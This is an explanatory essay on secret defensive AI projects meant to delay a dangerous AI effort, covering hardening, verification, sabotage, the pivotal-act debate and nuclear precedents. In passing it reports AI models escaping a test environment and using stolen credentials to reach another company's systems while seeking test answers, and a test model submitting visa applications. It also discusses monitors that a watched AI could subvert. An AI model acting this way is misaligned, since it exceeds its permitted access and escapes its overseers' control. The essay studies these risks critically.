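# Secretly developing defensive AI to delay a dangerous project: ethics, strategy and the risk of self-deception

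## What is a secret defensive AI project, and how could it delay a dangerous one?

In a secret defensive AI project, developers hide some or all of their work from outsiders while building technology to block, slow or blunt another AI project that they believe could end in catastrophe. Defenders of this approach propose it as a fallback in case governments do not stop a reckless developer.

In this debate, a dangerous project is an AI development effort that others believe, rightly or wrongly, could cause a catastrophe. They may fear that the developers will lose control of the system, that someone will misuse it, or that whoever controls it will seize power. Most of these fears concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Much of the danger depends on whether the system is aligned, meaning that its goals and constraints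 are the ones its developers intended. Alignment doesn't remove all the danger, because a tyrant could still use a perfectly obedient system to do harm.

In November 2026, some forecasters began to expect very powerful AI much sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that help from AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Largely on that evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the second development is unlikely by then, because METR looked only at the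 automation of AI research, and automating every other field may require data that AI researchers cannot easily collect.

Lifland and colleagues also judge that companies are not on track to align such systems, and they call for a pause. Governments may not agree to one. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the most advanced models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

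A countermeasure is any technology built to block or slow a dangerous project, or to limit its harm. Countermeasures range from software updates to sabotage, and can be divided into three kinds. Hardening protects possible targets, verification tools let outsiders check what AI hardware is doing, and disabling tools damage or interrupt the dangerous project.

### Hardening

An AI system that has escaped its developers, or a criminal with a capable AI system, needs a way into other people's computers. Either can get in through software flaws, and the most common form of hardening is to find and fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.

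Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a public example. In April 2026 the company said it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could search their own code for flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

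Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them. This count was made well within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before publishing a flaw. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

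These measures would make the world somewhat more resilient to a dangerous AI system, but they wouldn't slow the project developing it. Better security at the leading AI companies is a partial exception, because it would hold back any rival that relied on copying their work. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

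When hardening goes as intended, it also doesn't interfere with other people's property, because whoever maintains the software decides whether to accept the repair. But searching for flaws creates a risk, because until they are repaired, a list of them is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Mythos Preview also wrote working attacks for many of the flaws it found.

### Verification tools

Verification tools act on AI chips and the data centres that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. These tools can delay a dangerous project only by making it possible for two governments that distrust each other to sign an agreement that slows the project.

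To enforce a rule against training runs above a certain size, inspectors first have to find the chips, either by visiting and counting them or by verifying each chip's rough location from the time its signals take to reach servers around the world. The data centre then keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspectors check it, for instance by re-running a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If a forbidden run would need 1 million, the inspectors must account for more than 6.2 million, about 86%, before they can rule it out. Because developers can spread one training run over many sites, the total unexplained hours across all the sites must stay below the limit.

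Scher and Thiergart found that most of these mechanisms needed years of research. Since then, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has proposed a gateway device that records a fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the centre's owner can later show that the declared work matches the record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws, which reveals something about the chip's activity without exposing the code. Scher and Thiergart had expected such evidence to be hard to rely on against a well-funded state trying to cheat. Physical inspection, the oldest method, is more dependable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it takes a great deal of labour and inspectors cannot watch a site continuously.

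All of this affects other people's property with their consent, which is what separates it from disabling tools. The same technology can fall into either category. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes programmable devices on AI chips that would block forbidden work. Such a device enforces the chip owner's own promise if the owner has accepted it under a treaty, but it is sabotage if someone puts it in the chip without telling the owner.

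### Disabling tools

A disabling tool acts on the dangerous project's data, software or hardware. It is the only one of the three kinds that delays the project directly, without needing anyone's agreement, but acting directly also means that it always interferes with someone else's property.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how states might use such tools against each other. Their ladder of escalation runs from spying to covert sabotage, which leaves a rival with a worse system than it expected, then to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. They compare the covert stage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that aimed to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. They think the expectation of sabotage would itself discourage a state from racing ahead, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after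 the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

States have sabotaged other countries' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's and the American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. A private group would not have the government backing that these saboteurs had.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) offers a test of when one developer is shutting down another by force. His definition of force includes any method that would "violate or threaten to violate private property or public communication norms", even if nobody gets hurt. Destroying a competitor's data or threatening to destroy it would both count.

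### How secret, and whose project?

Secrecy comes in degrees. In its mildest form, the public knows that a project exists and who runs it, but not its methods or findings. Project Glasswing has worked this way. For flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but it lets anyone confirm later that the company already had the description when it published the hash. Such confidentiality can also loosen over time. Anthropic at first required its partners to stay silent, and ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* describes how it lifted that requirement within weeks.

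In a deeper form of secrecy, only a government or some other overseer outside the project knows that it exists. The value of this oversight depends on the overseer's powers, because an official who is merely told about a project informally has not approved it and may be unable to stop it. In the deepest form, nobody outside the project knows about it, so nobody outside can object or point out a mistake.

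A company, nonprofit or state agency could run such a project, as could a few insiders secretly using their employer's computers. Companies own the chips and employ the specialists, but a company that builds advanced AI also competes with the project it proposes to slow. A nonprofit has less of this conflict of interest but usually far less computing power. Insiders would have to deceive their own colleagues first.

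The company, the nonprofit and the insiders are private actors because no public authority has decided that the project should go ahead. A state agency is a public actor, even if it is secretive and has little or no agreement from other countries. The distinction depends on who makes that decision, regardless of who employs the engineers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the US government could contract the chip designer Nvidia to develop verification hardware, which would be a public project in a private laboratory. Glasswing was Anthropic's own project, and therefore private, although the company discussed the model with US officials and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* mentions several weeks of work with the government before about 150 more organisations gained access.

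Who holds a disabling tool may matter more than anything else about it. Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to shut down runaway AI in an emergency by destroying hardware. But he thinks the teams building AGI are the wrong people to plan this, because rivals who learn of the plan will become afraid and take greater risks to stay ahead.

### The pivotal act

Critch was arguing against the "pivotal act", an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk. The term first appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, according to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, and spread more widely from 2021. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In the debate over AI projects, the term usually refers more narrowly to a single action, typically taken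 with the help of advanced AI, that stops all other actors from building dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that such an act is necessary. He estimates that five other developers would gain the power to destroy the world within about two years of the first, so the first would have to stop the others while they were still few. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the processors that AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to show how powerful an act would have to be. He also holds that no AI that is safe because it is weak could do the job.

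The forum post objects to how people often stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years. One reply reasonably points out that a six-year delay would qualify if someone had a plan that needed six years to succeed. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes that many people and institutions could bring about the same change of course through many smaller acts.

### Three cases

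Most of the disagreement about secret defensive projects becomes clearer with particular projects in view, and three of them cover most of the range.

In case A, a group uses a strong AI system to find serious flaws in widely used software, prepares the fixes confidentially and then releases them. This is hardening, and the secrecy has an end date. Project Glasswing closely resembles this case.

In case B, a company or nonprofit secretly trains a strong AI system to defend against another AI system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed confidential defensive AI of this general kind. The system might spot and repel attacks. The most ambitious version would match one of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act, a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising. Case B is the hardest to classify because the same system could repair software or disable a rival, depending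 on its instructions and whether it follows them. It is also a powerful AI whose alignment few or no outsiders can check, so an outsider who discovered it might reasonably call it a dangerous project.

In case C, a private group builds a covert tool that can disable a rival's hardware, and no government knows. The tool may go unused for years, so building it and using it are separate decisions, and someone could defend the first while condemning the second. Using it would delay the rival directly, by destroying or shutting down property that the group has no right to interfere with.

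## What is the argument for acting privately when governments do not?

The case for private action rests on five premises. In their strongest form they are:

1. A dangerous project could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo, up to and including human extinction.
2. If nobody interferes, some project will eventually cause one.
3. Governments will not stop that project in time.
4. A private actor can delay it for long enough to matter.
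5. Acting is less risky than waiting, even after counting the ways in which acting could go wrong.

Anyone who accepts all five will think that a capable group that does nothing exposes everybody else to a larger risk than necessary.

The claim that some project will cause the catastrophe assumes only that there will be many developers and that one of them will be careless, even if none is malicious. As chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, more people become able to build a dangerous system, and at least one defender of pivotal acts expects that a home computer will eventually be enough. Critics of private action then have to explain what would prevent the catastrophe.

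People who doubt that governments will act usually point to the race between companies and between countries. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao compares the race to the Manhattan Project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The article calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. A government that slows AI would put that money at risk and might give the lead to a rival country.

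Projects differ in how much of this argument they need. The group in case A, which finds and repairs software flaws, hardly needs it, because the repairs are useful even if governments act and even if the repairs delay nobody. The group in case C, which builds a covert tool to disable a rival's hardware, needs every premise. For case B, the secretly trained defensive AI, the hardest premise to establish is that acting is less risky than waiting, since the defence is itself a powerful AI system. None of the five premises is about secrecy, so to justify it a group also has to show that the project would fail, or do more harm, in the open.

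### The fire department

One objection is that nobody appointed the private actor to decide for everyone else. In an online exchange about pivotal acts, one defender answered that a fire department isn't a government, and that it should put out a burning building first and get everyone's input afterwards. The defender meant this only for threats that would soon kill everyone. Delaying a cure for cancer by two years would be a tragedy, but the defender did not count it as the same kind of emergency.

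The comparison with a fire department shows that consultation can sometimes wait, but a fire department has its authority before a fire starts. The public pays for it, the law defines what it may do, and residents know who will come when they call. A group that secretly builds a disabling tool is more like a neighbour who breaks down a door because he smells smoke. Most people would forgive the neighbour, since others can smell the smoke too and a mistake would only damage a door. With AI, experts disagree about how near the danger is, and the group might cause a disaster itself.

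The critic in the same exchange expected governments and large companies to stay well ahead of individuals, so that they could contain a dangerous AI after somebody had built it by denying it resources and exposing its plans. As evidence that governments can be competent, the critic cited nuclear non-proliferation and American export controls on advanced chips, but admitted that research making viruses more dangerous was a strong counterexample. The critic would be much more open to drastic action if a single lab were about to build an AI able to destroy the world. So much of the disagreement is about how much warning the world will get and how many actors will be strong enough to respond.

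### What Yudkowsky concedes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is melting or burning all GPUs, but he doesn't think anyone could realistically do it. He explained in an online discussion that he uses the example partly because he can reassure horrified people that it isn't realistic. It would require releasing microscopic machines into the open air and relying on them to find every GPU farm without harming people or vital infrastructure. Yudkowsky thinks aligning an AI to do this would be much harder than aligning one to carry out the easiest pivotal act he can think of.

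He also admits a political problem that he doesn't know how to solve. He doesn't expect the owners of the leading AI labs, or their governments, to knowingly agree to any deliberate pivotal act. He could more easily picture Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, forming a walled-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. Still, he thinks the political problem looks much less impossible than aligning the AI.

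Other participants doubted that such a team would keep control. One expected the nearest authority to arrest its members as soon as they acted, confiscate the AI and use it for other goals. A pact with a small country might not help, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the system and would have a legitimate complaint about their destroyed property. Another participant noted that ordinary processors can do much of the work GPUs do, and that chip designers could study the machines and design chips to escape them.

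These objections also apply to less spectacular projects. A private group that disables a rival's hardware has to keep the rival from rebuilding while the police, and perhaps an army, are looking for the group.

### Critch's rebuttal

In an April 2022 post, Andrew Critch accepts much of the argument. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction if its developers don't align it with great care, and that if one group builds a safe AGI while other projects keep running, one of those projects will likely build an unsafe one. He would reword the second claim to say that the world, not the first group, "allows" the other projects to continue.

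The change matters because the usual conclusion, which Critch says does not follow, is that the first group must use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can demonstrate them to neutral, influential people who had not believed such things were possible. Those people can then help put rules in place. Critch doesn't want to leave regulation to governments alone and expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, but he rejects the assumption that one company has to do all the work and make all the judgement calls.

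He also thinks planning to use force does damage long before anyone uses it. The project has to hire people who will take, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions stop wanting to work with them. As the team grows, its members know each other less well. A new colleague who questions the plan may look like a potential traitor, which makes honest disagreement harder just when the team needs it. If the group gets a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can shut them down or prepare a defence.

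Employees also change jobs and talk, so rivals learn of the plan, which sets off the fear and risk-taking that Critch warns of. Rivals may worry about their physical safety as well as their property. The company's own management has reason to worry too. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, his June 2022 sequel, Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether developers who would do this to competitors might one day sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their own employer.

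Critch can approve of emergency shutdown tools and still oppose AI developers building them. He thinks a tool aimed specifically at hardware would be far better than explosives if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. But if an AGI carried out the shutdown, or even just prescribed it, people would have to trust a system that might be deceiving them during an already dangerous operation.

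Critch offers these as predictions and doesn't measure any of the effects. They are most convincing for disabling tools. They are less convincing for a team that repairs other people's software, because it can recruit ordinary security engineers and its rivals have little reason to fear it. They are also more convincing for a company racing to AGI than for, say, a nonprofit without much computing power.

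Secrecy strengthens one part of his case, because a group that hides its work cannot change minds by publicly showing what its system can do. It could still show a government in confidence, but then it would be relying on an institution whose expected failure is the reason for acting privately.

### Replies to the sequel

In the sequel, Critch tries to show what could replace a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the devices and installed them in their own territories. He doesn't predict that the process would succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because the world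 would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people willing to attack everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that the proposal sounded gentle mainly because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter suggested that perhaps nobody in the discussion could name a plan that was both strong enough and politically acceptable.

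Yudkowsky's questions are valid because spreading a coercive system across many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, and a country that refuses to join may be the one with the dangerous project. But the questions apply equally to a private group that wants to do the same thing. It would also have to monitor the world's computers and deal with those who resist, with less legitimacy and fewer people.

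The technical discussion that followed raised a problem for disabling tools in general. One commenter, who clearly knew hardware security, pointed out that many famous attacks on chips work only under narrow conditions, and that engineers can build simple, special-purpose systems that are effectively impossible to hack. Another replied that a system for detecting rogue AI could not be simple, because it must process large amounts of data and be updated often, so the AI it monitored might be able to subvert it. False alarms would also be dangerous, because if the pulse device is in practice a missile warhead, a mistaken detection in another country means firing a missile at that country.

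In a separate thread about the sequel, one defender of pivotal acts said that a "safer" option could mean one that is less likely to *cause* a disaster or one that is less likely to be *followed by* a disaster. American regulators who blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but in the defender's view the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project that refuses to act harms nobody directly, but a careless project may cause a catastrophe a year later. The defender also objected to treating pivotal acts as something that decent people don't discuss, because people would then have to improvise one if it proved necessary.

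An opponent in that thread replied that looking for a pivotal act limits the search to sudden, dramatic moves and leads people to neglect measures such as one that gets a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety more seriously. The opponent gave roughly a 2–5% chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution. They suspected that the two sides differed mostly in how abruptly they expected AI to improve and how likely they thought disaster was. Someone who is almost certain of disaster may accept a gamble that a more hopeful person would refuse. The defender rejected this reading and compared a pivotal act to the specific key that opens a specific lock.

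### How far governments now act

Critch wrote when governments had hardly begun to regulate advanced AI. His proposal depends on officials changing their minds when they see alarming capabilities, and in 2026 American officials partly did. In May, the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of innovation without guardrails.

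The US government then took stronger measures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. So the government can interrupt a leading developer's business at short notice, although Nolan found that it did so with few rules and little transparency.

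These restrictions covered models that companies were selling or about to sell, but much of the danger may arise before that stage. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about releases would not have stopped OpenAI from running it internally.

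In September the administration turned to voluntary commitments, and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. President Trump rejected the industry's proposed slowdown the same month.

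The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

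The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's task force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force first acted in response to an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting such incidents, and one leader is building a reporting system. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting.

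Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission binding powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far these powers apply to a system that a developer uses only internally. The Commission also has less practical leverage over a company that trains its models elsewhere and could survive without European customers.

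The most direct official alternative to private action is so far only a proposal. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion article for The Hill, calls on the government to build such a defense. Rob Wasinger worked in the first Trump administration, and Jianli Yang is a former Tiananmen student leader.

They want an early-warning system with mandatory incident reports, independent monitoring, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. They also want a way to shut down dangerous computing inside the United States. Cutting grid power would not be enough, so the shutdown would have to cover the data centres' backup generators and perhaps the chips. Finally, they want an emergency firewall to isolate dangerous foreign AI operations from American networks, and a crisis channel to Beijing.

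Their shutdown power would apply only to an imminent, independently verified threat to human existence that left no safer alternative. Congress would define the triggers beforehand, an independent body would authorise each shutdown quickly, courts and Congress would then review it, and the order would expire automatically. This arrangement resembles a real fire department much more closely than a secret private group does. It also gives the emergency tools that Critch wanted to somebody other than an AI developer.

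The proposal would still leave gaps, because a threat that built up slowly might never look imminent enough, and a firewall would protect American networks without stopping the foreign project that threatened them. Wasinger and Yang accept that the task force cannot build the system in 120 days, so they ask it to design the architecture, propose legislation and start the technical work.

So the claim that governments will not act in time may still prove right, but as of December 2026 it is too simple. Officials have tested models, delayed releases and set deadlines, mostly in response to alarming capabilities or incidents. But neither the accord nor the task force has given anyone the power to order a company to stop training a model. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, Congress may have only months to act on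 whatever the task force recommends.

American policy also changed several times within one year, so it is hard to defend a confident forecast that governments will fail to act. A group that makes this forecast should at least say what evidence would change its mind. It should also ask whether its secrecy is contributing to the failure, because officials are less likely to act if the people with the most worrying evidence hide it.

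### Engineers who work in the open

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working publicly on verification tools that could make an AI slowdown possible.

The demand for such tools comes partly from inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

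No company can get that option alone. If one slows down, less cautious rivals move ahead, and if all of them promise to slow down, each has to wonder whether the others are cheating. In a discussion published by the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris describes the same problem between countries, saying that if one American lab slows and China doesn't, the lab has given up its lead. Verification addresses the suspicion of cheating directly, which a secret countermeasure cannot do.

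The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, explains that if governments agreed today to pause training, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could switch back on for permitted work. A pause would then cost much less, and the survey concludes that governments would be more likely to agree to one.

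If governments fail to act partly because a slowdown is too expensive and impossible to check, private engineers can help by removing those obstacles, without taking the decision away from anyone. Their work would almost have to be open, because a government will not let a rival install monitoring equipment in its data centres unless its own experts can examine the design. But verification tools are little help against a developer whose government refuses every agreement, which is when the argument for a disabling tool is strongest.

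### When would acting lower the risk?

The premise that acting is less risky than waiting can be written as a comparison. Let *d* be the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of catastrophe, *q* the chance that the defensive project itself causes one, and *a* the chance added by provoking others, for instance by making a rival race faster. Measured in percentage points, and treating the risks as small enough to add up, acting lowers the total risk only if

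*d* > *q* + *a*

and the gain is *d* − *q* − *a*. The following numbers are purely illustrative.

| Project's own risk | *d* | *q* | *a* | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| None | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If the project's own risk, *q*, is low, the project makes the world 2 points safer. If *q* is 5 points and nothing else changes, the project makes the world 2 points more dangerous. It breaks even when *q* is 3 points. Developers have strong incentives to underestimate *q*, so a group that honestly believes it is making the world safer may be making it more dangerous.

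A gain above zero is not enough to justify acting alone, because the group could have spent its effort on something else. Suppose the same people could lower the risk by 3 points by persuading governments. Acting alone at *q* = 1 lowers it by only 2 points, so it is the worse choice. Even a project with no risk of its own would only match persuasion. This comparison also leaves out moral objections to risking other people's lives without their consent.

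Breaking the benefit *d* into steps also shrinks the estimate quickly. If the dangerous project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the countermeasure has a 50% chance of delaying it, and a delay has a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, then *d* is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. A group that leaves out the last number because it assumes somebody will use the extra time well will get 10.

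Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would start from a much higher chance of catastrophe. If it is 90%, the same two halves make *d* 22.5 points, and a project with *q* = 5 and *a* = 2 gains 15.5. But in case B, where the countermeasure is itself a powerful AI, a higher chance of catastrophe also means a higher *q*. If alignment is so hard that other developers will almost certainly fail at it, the group's own system is likely to be dangerous too. With *q* at 30, the gain becomes a loss of 9.5 points. To justify a low *q*, the group has to show that its system is much easier to align than its rival's, perhaps because it is weaker or has a narrower task, but Yudkowsky doubts that an AI weak enough to be safe could do the job.

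In case C, the decision is more likely to depend on *a*. A covert disabling tool may have little chance of ending the world by itself, but a rival state that discovers it could mistake a private attack for a government's and retaliate. Discovery would also make officials less willing to listen to the group, or to others who share its concerns. If that reduces the 3 points that persuasion could have gained, *a* should include the reduction too.

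## How much time can a countermeasure buy?

The length of a delay depends on how much of the dangerous project's capacity the countermeasure destroys and how fast the developers rebuild it. It also depends on whether they then hide or protect their work, and on whether other projects continue.

### Calculating the setback

AI progress depends heavily on effective computing power, which is the amount of computation a developer's chips can do, adjusted for better training methods that get more out of the same chips. Suppose a project's effective computing power doubles every *T* months, and a disabling tool leaves it with a fraction *f*. To get back to its old level the project has to grow by a factor of 1/*f*, which takes log2(1/*f*) doublings. So the setback in months is about

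*T* × log2(1/*f*)

If *T* is 6, a project that loses half its computing power needs one doubling, or 6 months, to recover. A project that loses nine tenths must grow tenfold to recover, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months.

| Computing power lost | Setback if *T* = 3 | Setback if *T* = 6 | Setback if *T* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.5 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| Half | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
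| Three quarters | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Nine tenths | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |

Small losses cause almost no delay, and the doubling time matters as much as the damage. The faster the field moves, the less delay the same damage causes. These values of *T* are only illustrations. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That estimate doesn't measure computing power, but if doubling times have shortened in the same proportion, the same damage now causes half as much delay.

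Estimates from this formula will often be too high, because destroying chips doesn't remove the engineers' knowledge of their training methods or the copies of data and model weights that the company probably keeps elsewhere. If the company has already trained the dangerous system and has a copy, destroying the chips that trained it may delay the next system but not this one.

A rich developer can shorten the setback further by renting chips, outbidding others for new ones, or reassigning chips that serve its customers. Suppose a company uses a quarter of its chips for the dangerous project and the rest to serve customers, and then loses half of all its chips. It can avoid any delay to the project by cutting its customers' share from three quarters of the original stock to one quarter, though it will lose income.

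An attack can also bring the project new money, for instance from a government that now sees the project as a matter of national security. Suppose this money cuts the doubling time from six months to three. A project that lost half its computing power then recovers its old level in three months, and after six months it has as much as it would have had without the attack. If the money keeps coming, the project moves ahead of its original schedule.

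The formula applies only to disabling tools. Hardening gives no delay of this kind, and an agreement backed by verification tools slows growth instead of destroying what already exists. If a dangerous system needs 16 times as much effective computing power as a project has today, the project needs four doublings, which take 24 months when *T* is 6. An agreement that stretches *T* to 12 raises this to 48 months, a delay of 24 months. That is longer than the delay from destroying nine tenths of the project's computing power, and it would be longer still if the dangerous system required more doublings. The agreement works only as long as the developers comply.

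So far we have assumed that there is only one project. If the leading project loses 20 months but an equally careless rival is four months behind it, the world gains four months. To gain all 20, the saboteurs would have to hit every project less than 20 months behind the leader, and each additional target raises the chance that someone catches them.

### Using the time

A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to make the eventual system less dangerous. Even a few extra months can help with hardening software, because maintainers already know of more flaws than they have had time to fix.

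An international agreement takes longer, because engineers have to finish the verification tools and diplomats have to negotiate. A six-month setback might be enough if the tools were nearly finished and governments were already negotiating, but it would help little if negotiations had not begun.

The gain for alignment research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much work remains. Some of that research also needs the most capable models, so a tool that holds those models back may slow safety researchers too. And if companies respond to the attack by sharing less with outsiders, and officials spend the next six months looking for the saboteurs, the world may be no better prepared when the delay ends.

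### Three attempts to delay a nuclear programme

States have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear facilities to keep it from getting the bomb. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says there had arguably been only three narrowly targeted attacks, excluding software sabotage.

The earliest was the heavy-water plant at Vemork in German-occupied Norway. German scientists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and Norwegian resistance fighters, with Allied support, tried to keep it from reaching them. A raid in February 1943 destroyed the production equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water, but the plant was running again within months. American bombers hit it in November. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

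Nobody can reliably estimate how long sabotage delayed the German nuclear programme, since it was still far from a bomb when the war ended and might have failed anyway. Unlike a private group, the Allies could attack again each time the Germans recovered, and they had little to lose by provoking an enemy they were already fighting.

In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts the claim by the strike's admirers that it kept Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. According to Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), which draws on Reiter's work, Iraq would have needed several years, and perhaps until well into the 1990s,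 to make enough plutonium for one bomb, and would have had to do so without alerting the French technicians and international inspectors at the site. Fields notes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the French government had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any military use.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. According to Reiter's figures, as repeated by Hot Air, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

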